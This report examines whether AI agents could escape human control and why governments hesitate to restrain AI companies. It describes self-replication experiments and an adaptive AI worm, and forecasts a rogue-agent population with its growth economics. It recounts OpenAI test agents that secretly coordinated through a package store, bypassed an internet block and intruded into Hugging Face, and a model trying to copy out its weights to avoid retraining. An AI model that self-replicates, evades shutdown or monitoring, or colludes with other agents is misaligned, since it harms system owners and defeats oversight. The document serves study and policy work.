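# Whether AI could spread beyond human control, and why governments hesitate to restrain AI companies

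## What counts as losing control of AI, and what counts as restraining a company

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about this in the early days of computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in AI capabilities have revived the concern. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

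One policy question is how quickly AI systems could begin to act, copy themselves or serve someone's purposes where neither their developers nor any regulator can stop them. The other is why governments are slow to place binding limits on the companies that build these systems.

An AI model is a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the program does well on a huge stock of examples. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable computers. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

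An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself over many steps. It may create files, act on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. During and after training, developers examine models and agents in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a computer system they intend to isolate from the outside.

### Four ways out of control

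*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, defines loss of control by an agent's effects, regardless of its motives. Loss of control occurs if, at some time *t*, the agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The first two conditions are written $a_t \notin \mathcal{A}(s_t)$ and $\Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$, where $s_t$ is the state of the agent's surroundings, $a_t$ the action, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of authorised actions and $\Delta$ the resulting change. A forbidden plan does not count, and neither does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. An auditor can therefore decide whether control was lost from computer records, without relying on the model's account of itself. However, the definition ignores severity, so misplacing a file counts as loss of control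 just as wrecking a power grid does.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment from the same study. Its 1,800 runs tested every combination of three conditions: pressure to reach a goal, weakened rules, and an opening to do something unsafe. Outside effects appeared only when the rules were weakened and the agent had an opening it could use, and they disappeared once the experimenters restored the rules. At least in this experiment, whether the agent overstepped depended on how people had set up its surroundings.

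An agent can also replicate autonomously, which means that it copies its own weights and software to other computers and runs there without human help. Switching off the original does not stop the copies. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks of firms that rent out computing power. In one laboratory study, though, researchers presented a file to a model as its own weights, and the model copied it to new servers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed two studies of replication that pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

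People can put a model beyond recall without the model doing anything. If a company publishes the weights, they spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Theft of the weights has much the same result without the company having chosen it, which is one reason Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen the protection of weights. Whoever runs a downloaded model still controls it, but regulators no longer have a single company to hold to account.

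Some people go further and deliberately release agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Conway and Moltbook, two projects that show how much existing agents can do on their own, including earning cryptocurrency to pay for their upkeep. It also reports credible fears among scientists that such systems could become something like an invasive species online.

The last way people could lose control of AI is by handing over decisions until they cannot take them back, even if no AI escapes. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Suppose a lender lets an AI system approve loans, lays off the staff who used to do it, and then finds that nobody left can judge whether a refusal was sound. The lender would have lost control gradually. AI companies show the same tendency when they use AI to supervise AI during development, as they increasingly do, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*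 warns that their staff may struggle to verify that supervision.

### Deviation, bounded loss, strict loss

Published definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the situation must be. For Bengio and colleagues, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans have lost the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 is broader still. It covers a system that operates outside its intended scope, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing could qualify under the bill but would not under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

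*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single threshold with degrees, measured by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. The paper compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall. Undoing the harm, like standing the fallen dominoes back up, is a separate task.

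Deviation is low on both measures. An OpenAI agent told to find the cheapest option for a purchase bought the item without asking. A coding agent wiped a company's entire database after being told to change nothing. Both incidents were a nuisance, or worse for the owner, but people could easily stop the harm.

Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and at high cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical computers, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until staff take the machines offline and begin a long recovery. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and the usual example is human extinction.

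To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four in the strict one. Because no scenario fell below the line, Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as true loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

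One weakness of the scheme is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a severe but brief event from a mild one that nobody can end, such as the publication of a model's weights. Published weights may do little harm for months, but no one can ever recall them.

Degrees of lost control also describe an event after it has happened, while officials need to know when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology offers a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research settings, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of such incidents. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

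### What a government can ask of a company

Restraint comes in forms that differ mainly in who has the last word on whether a model goes out.

| Form of restraint | What the company has to do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a promise that it wrote and may rewrite | The company |
| Duty to disclose | Report incidents, test results or safety plans | The company |
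| Outside audit | Open its records or systems to an independent reviewer | The company |
| Testing before release | Submit the model for examination before customers get it | The company, with the results known |
| Power to block a release | Hold the model back if the government objects | The government may say no |
| Licence | Obtain permission first | The government must say yes |

A binding restraint is a legal duty or prohibition backed by penalties, so voluntary commitments do not count. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that state what precautions they will take once a model reaches a given level of ability. Because these commitments are voluntary, companies can revise them without penalty, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that some have since done so when their models crossed the earlier thresholds.

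Disclosure requirements are the lightest binding restraint on a company. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. This helps inform officials, who know far less about the models than developers do, but a company can carry on once it has reported.

Audits and tests go further, but their value depends on access and method. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in each. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions, because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being evaluated. A government that requires testing may therefore get reassuring results that are weak evidence of how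 a model behaves in real use.

Blocking powers and licences resemble the rules for new medicines and nuclear plants, but a power over release doesn't stop an agent from escaping a test environment before release, and it doesn't affect weights that are already public. The ranking is also rough because a disclosure duty with heavy fines may change more behaviour than a licence that officials grant to everyone who applies.

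In the United States, preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. It can impose restraints on companies or remove restraints that states have imposed.

### Collingridge's dilemma, and why speed matters

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why it is hard to control a technology at the right time. Early on, a society can still change the technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms, workers and customers have come to rely on the technology and will defend it.

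Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on limited evidence may establish a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. A government that acts slowly is therefore not necessarily negligent.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial countries have managed many technological dangers well despite the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cut car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the roads. Nuclear power and civil aviation also came under control, even though engineers could not fully calculate the risks in advance. Both had few sites or standard designs, competent operators, and several layers of protection in their equipment and procedures. The article finds a poorer record where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on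 how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

AI has features of both groups. A frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers is somewhat like a reactor, in that a few skilled organisations operate it and officials know whom to contact. An open-weight model is on strangers' computers in many countries. Releasing or losing the weights moves the technology from the manageable group to the unmanageable one in one irreversible step. Collingridge advised keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can correct later. By that standard, publishing weights deserves more care than almost any other decision a developer makes.

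Speed thus connects the two questions. Control is possible only after a danger becomes visible and before the technology is out of reach, and the length of that period depends on how fast AI spreads and how fast governments move. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. An ability that first appears on one company's servers may therefore be available for download within a year. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years.

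Even a law that passes in time may become outdated. Some governments based the legal duties for a model on the computing power used to train it. Developers then found that a model also improves if it computes for longer while it answers, and a threshold based on training doesn't account for that gain.

### Reluctance as a claim to test

None of this shows that governments are reluctant, because legislatures are slow about most things and officials may sincerely doubt the evidence. Signs of reluctance would include a government leaving a power it already has unused, or dropping a rule after companies object.

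If governments really are reluctant to restrain AI companies, there are several competing explanations. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its rules or regulators to its own advantage. Structural power is the influence companies have without asking for anything, because governments depend on their investment. Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue; when it is low, a politician gains little by confronting a rich industry. Wishful thinking may also play a part. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites fisheries research that found political pressure tends to settle scientific uncertainty in favour of more exploitation.

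Nine cases, four about escape and five about governments, put these ideas to the test:

- Forecasts and experiments on self-copying test whether an agent could spread from computer to computer, and how soon.
- The entry of OpenAI's models into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 tests whether a test environment can hold a frontier model.
- Anthropic's four incidents, with those at Meta and Google, test whether the OpenAI case was a fluke.
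- Open-weight models test how long a frontier ability stays in the hands of a few companies.
- The White House's handling of new models in May and June 2026 tests whether a government that sees a danger will claim a say before release.
- American state laws, and the attempts to override them, test whether industry pressure explains the lack of binding rules.
- The European Union's AI Act, set beside British and Chinese policy, tests whether hesitation is peculiar to the United States.
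- Washington's response to the intrusions, from July to December 2026, tests whether public alarm leads to binding restraint.
- The share-price fall of autumn 2026 tests whether dependence on AI investment holds governments back.

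## Could AI copy itself across the internet? A forecast and the experiments

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, forecast that AI agents would begin copying themselves from computer to computer in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November of that year. He started from AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival to build ever stronger models, called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Ånestrand kept much of that story and added what he calls rogue AIs, which replicate and run without human oversight. Most of these agents carry on with a job that a person gave them at launch, so being rogue has little to do with motive here.

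### The steps in the forecast

The forecast depends on five steps:

1. **Weights.** A developer publishes the weights of a model that can look after itself, about six months after the first such model exists. Early in 2027 the stronger Agent-2 also leaks, because a cloud company notices that customers are running it on rented servers, and someone there copies the weights and sells access.
2. **Computers.** The agents rent servers from cloud companies. Where the companies check who is paying, the agents use false identities or human helpers.
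3. **Money.** The people who launch the agents often supply some cryptocurrency. After that the agents earn their keep, legally or otherwise.
4. **Copying.** The agents replicate onto the new servers without help.
5. **Surviving shutdown.** Governments hunt the most harmful agents, but they cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much.

All five have to work. An agent that can copy itself but cannot pay rent disappears when the first bill falls due.

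Ånestrand expects that in November 2026, 70% of the agents will be earning money, 20% will be working for states as cyberweapons, 7% will have miscellaneous goals, and 3% will be trying to do damage. He thinks the earners will dominate because their owners give them a head start and because an agent that only earns money can pay for more copies.

### What the population needs in order to grow

In the forecast, the population grows exponentially, because each copy speeds up the creation of more, until bottlenecks slow it down. Ånestrand puts it at about 100,000 instances in November 2026, 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. A wave of 1,000 agents in July would have to double about every 18 days to reach 100,000 by November. If the population reaches 1 million in April, it doubles about every month and a half over the winter, and then only about every four months. A reply on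 the forum LessWrong that appears to be Ånestrand's puts the ceiling at a few million instances, because Agent-2 is such a large model.

A simple model shows what growth like this requires. Suppose each copy costs $c$ dollars a day to run and earns $r$, and that launching another copy costs $s$ dollars, including a reserve to live on until it finds work. A population of $N$ copies then saves $N(r-c)$ dollars a day, which pays for $N(r-c)/s$ new copies. If cloud companies and police shut down a fraction $\delta$ of the copies each day, the daily growth rate $g$ and the doubling time $T$ are

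$$g = \frac{r-c}{s} - \delta, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}.$$

Without shutdowns, the population grows only when $r$ exceeds $c$. Shutdowns raise the bar, and $r$ then has to exceed $c + s\delta$.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of a server that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour. The midpoint, $36 a day, is a realistic value for $c$. The other figures below are illustrative.

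| | Good earnings | Poor earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per day, $c$ | $36 | $36 |
| Earnings per day, $r$ | $54 | $40 |
| Cost of launching a copy, $s$ | $360 | $360 |
| Doubling time with no shutdowns | 14 days | 62 days |
| Doubling time if 2% of copies are shut down each day | 23 days | None: the population halves every 78 days |

With good earnings and no shutdowns, 1,000 copies grow to 100,000 in three months. If each copy earns about a quarter less, the same growth takes more than thirteen months.

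Growth depends most on the gap between earnings and cost. In the poor-earnings case, a 10% rise in rent stretches the doubling time from 62 days to about 620, and a 10% fall in earnings stops growth altogether. A 10% rise in the cost of launching a copy adds only a week. Starting with ten times as many copies doesn't change the doubling time, but the population reaches any given size a little over three doublings sooner. The shutdown rate matters nearly as much, because it determines whether a small profit is enough to sustain growth.

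A lasting profit is doubtful if the weights are public, because anyone can rent the same server and offer the same work, and competition should push the price down towards $c$. Honest competitors also don't have to pay for false identities or lose servers to the police. At $36 a day each, 100,000 copies would owe $1.3 billion a year in rent and would have to earn more than that just to maintain their numbers. They could get around this through fraud, which brings in money that honest competitors give up, or by stealing computing time, which eliminates the rent. The experiments of 2026 mostly concern this kind of theft.

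### An agent that breaks in and copies itself

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, put an agent on one server and a deliberately insecure website on another. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second server and install a full working copy there, including the weights, the software that runs them and the agent's tools. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not public, so the researchers had those models copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

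| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Runs that ended in a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
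| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because they got better at the steps after the hacking. Claude Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it usually failed to move an enormous file and get a model running at the other end. Opus 4.6 could do both. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, even though it needs only one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models.

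These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, so it made a working copy in only 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, since users can remove them.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from successful copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. Multiplying the success rates for all three steps gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the chain, if the agent gets one attempt at each target. In a separate test on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to the fourth in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy could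 still continue.

The targets were easy to attack. Each had a single weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, the site held the login details the agent needed, and the prompt named the target. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find an insecure server with suitable GPUs and, for the largest model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues did not test this step, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. However, they did not tune the models or the software for the task, so higher success rates may be possible.

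### A worm in a closed network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, gave their agents more machines and more time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes how they built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, so owners can stop one by repairing those weaknesses. This worm contained an open-weight model that worked out a new approach for each machine. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on one GPU. The team didn't retrain it but added software to manage its memory and tools.

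The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, without human direction, it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm spread despite frequent failures because its copies kept trying. The agents correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because of mistakes in the code the model wrote.

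This design affects the growth calculation because a worm of this kind does not need a GPU on every machine it infects. Five of the 33 machines stood in for computers with GPUs, and copies on the other 28 used a model running elsewhere. The worm's owner also pays no rent, since the victims supply the hardware and electricity.

The result should be discounted somewhat because the researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine. They also served the model from a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several networks at once, which meant the main runs did not test whether the worm could install its own model. In a separate test, the worm did so in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting from a single GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did.

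The worm also changed its own code several times after a failed attempt, so the team put the barriers around the network in a layer of software that the agents could not reach. They also checked infected machines directly, because a worm that can rewrite itself can corrupt its own logs. An auditor may therefore not be able to rely on computer records to establish loss of control, at least when the agent has access to them.

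When an agent steals its computers, growth no longer depends on whether $r$ exceeds $c$. The population grows if each copy makes more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If a copy reaches $m$ suitable machines in its lifetime and succeeds against a fraction $p$ of them, this means $pm > 1$. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy has to reach more than three suitable machines. At the 6% that Qwen3.5-122B managed on the third step of its chain, it has to reach about 17. A copy has enough time for this, since one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and the median company needs 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite. Neither experiment measured $m$, the number of insecure machines within reach, on the real internet.

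### Copying to keep a service running

In both of those experiments, researchers told the agent to spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5, February 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary work. The researchers ran each agent as a service on a cluster of computers and told it to keep the service available. An automatic process then kept removing copies of the service to save resources. The instructions did not mention replication, but the only lasting solution was for the agent to set up a separate copy of itself that the process did not control.

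The researchers tested 21 model versions, none released after mid-2025. Most noticed the problem and launched extra copies, but 14 of the 21 never solved it. Those 14 typically added copies to the group that the process was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, setting up a separate copy in 70% of runs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40%. Some models made far more copies than the job needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of its runs and still solved the problem only 20% of the time.

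The test is weak evidence about escape, because the agents already had permission to start programs on the cluster and did not have to break in, move their weights or pay for anything. But it shows that an agent can copy itself as a side effect of a harmless instruction. A company that gives an agent wide permissions and tells it to keep a service running may end up with copies nobody asked for.

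Whether agents would try to spread without being told to is much less clear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, although the models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Researchers have provoked attempts in the laboratory. In one study that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. In Ånestrand's forecast, people send the agents out, so the forecast does not depend on spontaneous attempts.

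As agents got better at this task, the two leading American developers gave it less weight in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first framework treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from that list of triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since an agent that can copy itself is dangerous mainly if it can also do harm. But the ability to replicate also determines whether anyone can switch a harmful agent off.

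### What has overtaken the judgement of February 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet operate autonomously over the long term. Within four months an open-weight model had broken into servers and reproduced itself across three of them, and a worm had run for a week without a human operator. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks, such as rebuilding a complex program without seeing its source code. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

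So the February judgement is out of date on copying, and on running for days in a network where nobody tries to stop the AI. It may still hold for surviving on the open internet, where stealth and anticipation matter most. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, showed that agents can get into a real company's computers, but it did not test whether they could stay there for months. None of the three experiments required an agent to earn the money to rent its computers or to get past a cloud company's identity checks.

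Some later documents repeat the cautious view, but they rely on older evidence and so are not independent checks on the experiments of May and June. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June paper on how outsiders might detect loss of control, states that agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, citing the UK institute's work from 2025. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described current abilities as insufficient for loss of control, citing Bengio and colleagues.

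The same delay affects the most systematic review of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues scored 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. Overall they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No property reached "highly plausible", and no study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

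Uuk and colleagues based their "speculative" rating for replication on two studies. In Pan and colleagues' study, a mid-sized open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when the researchers gave it direct access to the target. Black and colleagues divided replication into 20 groups of smaller tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at least an even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of them. Uuk and colleagues still read that study as evidence that models fell short of full replication. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, although their review came out in October 2026. Under their scoring rules, the Palisade and Toronto experiments would probably move replication up to "weakly plausible", since both found that agents could replicate in artificial conditions.

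It may never rise much further by this method. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous abilities in realistic conditions, and nobody should release a worm on the internet to see how far it spreads. They also left out cases in which people deliberately give up control, so their review has little bearing on the route Ånestrand considers most likely.

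### No confirmed population by December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI population that sustains itself on computers it has rented or stolen. Projects such as Conway, whose agents earn cryptocurrency towards their upkeep, come closest to raising the money this would require, but covering some of an agent's bills takes far less money than financing exponential growth.

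On this evidence, the forecast was wrong about November 2026. It described governments setting up teams within months to hunt the agents, newspapers reporting on them, and the public briefly panicking. A hundred thousand agents behaving as forecast would be hard to miss. A smaller or quieter population might escape notice, and *Signals in the Noise* warns that early agents may leave obvious traces but more capable ones could learn to hide them.

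Ånestrand's forecast was much closer on ability. He expected the first model that could replicate by itself in early 2026, and one that people could download about six months later. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, could do the technical work in most of Palisade's runs, and by May people could download models that copied themselves at least some of the time. But the wave did not follow. Perhaps the agents could not have made a profit or avoided shutdown, or perhaps few people tried to launch them. Better models would help agents do both, and more people will have such models as the gap between open and closed models narrows. If the problem was that few people tried, a single determined group could change that.

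### How much power would rogue AIs have?

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, believes that rogue AIs will exist but may have little power to force people or governments to do anything. A population of them could then be permanent without controlling anything, much like computer viruses.

There are good reasons to believe this. Agents that have to pay their own rent would spend most of their time earning it, and an agent that caused visible damage would draw the attention of the people most able to remove it. The agents would also lack computing power. If each copy ran on its own GPU, 100,000 copies would use 100,000 GPUs, and manufacturers have shipped millions of the types that Guan and colleagues used. Ånestrand agrees in part. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a post he wrote while preparing the forecast, he called the first wave of agents "too dumb to be a major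 concern".

The same post compares four other fictional stories about escaped AI. In two of them, a very capable model escapes unnoticed, keeps improving, and defeats humanity. In a third, weak agents leak onto the internet early and openly, and become one disruption among many. The writers disagree about how an escape would happen, and those who expect catastrophe assume that a very capable model gets out unnoticed. Achiam's view is most convincing for weak models that escape openly.

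One reply to Achiam is that an AI population can do great harm without coercing anyone. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, later that year, did more than $10 billion of damage, several times the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control. Neither worm was intelligent or able to bargain. A worm that adapts to each machine would be harder to stop, because no single fix would end it.

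The population could also become more dangerous than the agents that start it. An agent can replace its weights when a better model appears and keep its money, accounts and servers. In the forecast, most of the agents already at large switch to Agent-2 after it leaks. States and terrorists could supply power that the agents lack. By mid-2027 in Ånestrand's scenario, a terrorist group is using a few copies of Agent-2 to develop a biological weapon.

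Defenders can upgrade too, and they have far more computers. In the forecast, leading companies use their own models to hunt rogue ones. Achiam's view is most likely to hold while the strongest models stay inside their developers' systems, where defenders can use them and rogue agents cannot. In Ånestrand's scenario, that stops being true in October 2027, when Agent-4, the most capable model in the world, breaks out of OpenBrain's computers.

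## OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers had told the agents in the self-copying experiments to break into other machines, but nobody had told these agents to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the exercises in a test environment without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

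Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

### From a note to an intrusion

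The events leading up to the incident began on 12 May, during a training run, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. An agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had opened the store to the agents so that they could install software, and had meant most of them to work separately. Other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May some had also used it to get around OpenAI's block on internet access.

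| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access | An internal OpenAI team, at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test run continue |
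| 4 July | The agents' heavy use of the store causes an outage | OpenAI's security responders, from 5 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July |
| 10 July | Agents find and share working Hugging Face logins | Nobody at OpenAI until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
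| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual logins starts an investigation | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |

One of the agents found 14 logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Starting from a single Hugging Face server process on 11 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

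Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion "end to end", but the company did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins only on 20 July, among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then it had also contacted the FBI.

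OpenAI noticed its own agents with the alert of 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access on 26 May, 11 days after access was renewed on 8 July, and nine days after the intrusion began on 10 July. The 11-day interval is close to the ten-day median for intrusions that Air and colleagues cite. Hugging Face took about three days to stop the agents, which it had never seen before.

Like OpenAI, the moderator of a public German programming wiki had early evidence. Reuters found that agents had also turned the wiki into a message board, according to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The moderator noticed the first odd posts on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while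 the agents created about 400.

### Why the warning of late May went nowhere

Some OpenAI staff saw what the agents were doing, but they were not the people who could have acted on it. Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. When the store failed on 4 July, a different group handled the outage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

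The company is still reviewing how this happened and has published no internal messages from the period. It is writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart, which suggests that such rules were missing. It also concedes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. A security team that finds a misused login usually looks for the vulnerability and fixes it. Investigating why agents on separate tasks were cooperating was a job for researchers on model behaviour, but staff were not required to contact them.

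So the responders treated the July outage as a fault in the store. They closed the known route, removed the exposed logins and rebuilt the system, which also happened to clear the message board. On 7 July the tests resumed with the same experimental model, which had been in training while agents used the first board. The repair had not changed the agents' tendency to look for other weaknesses, and they were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

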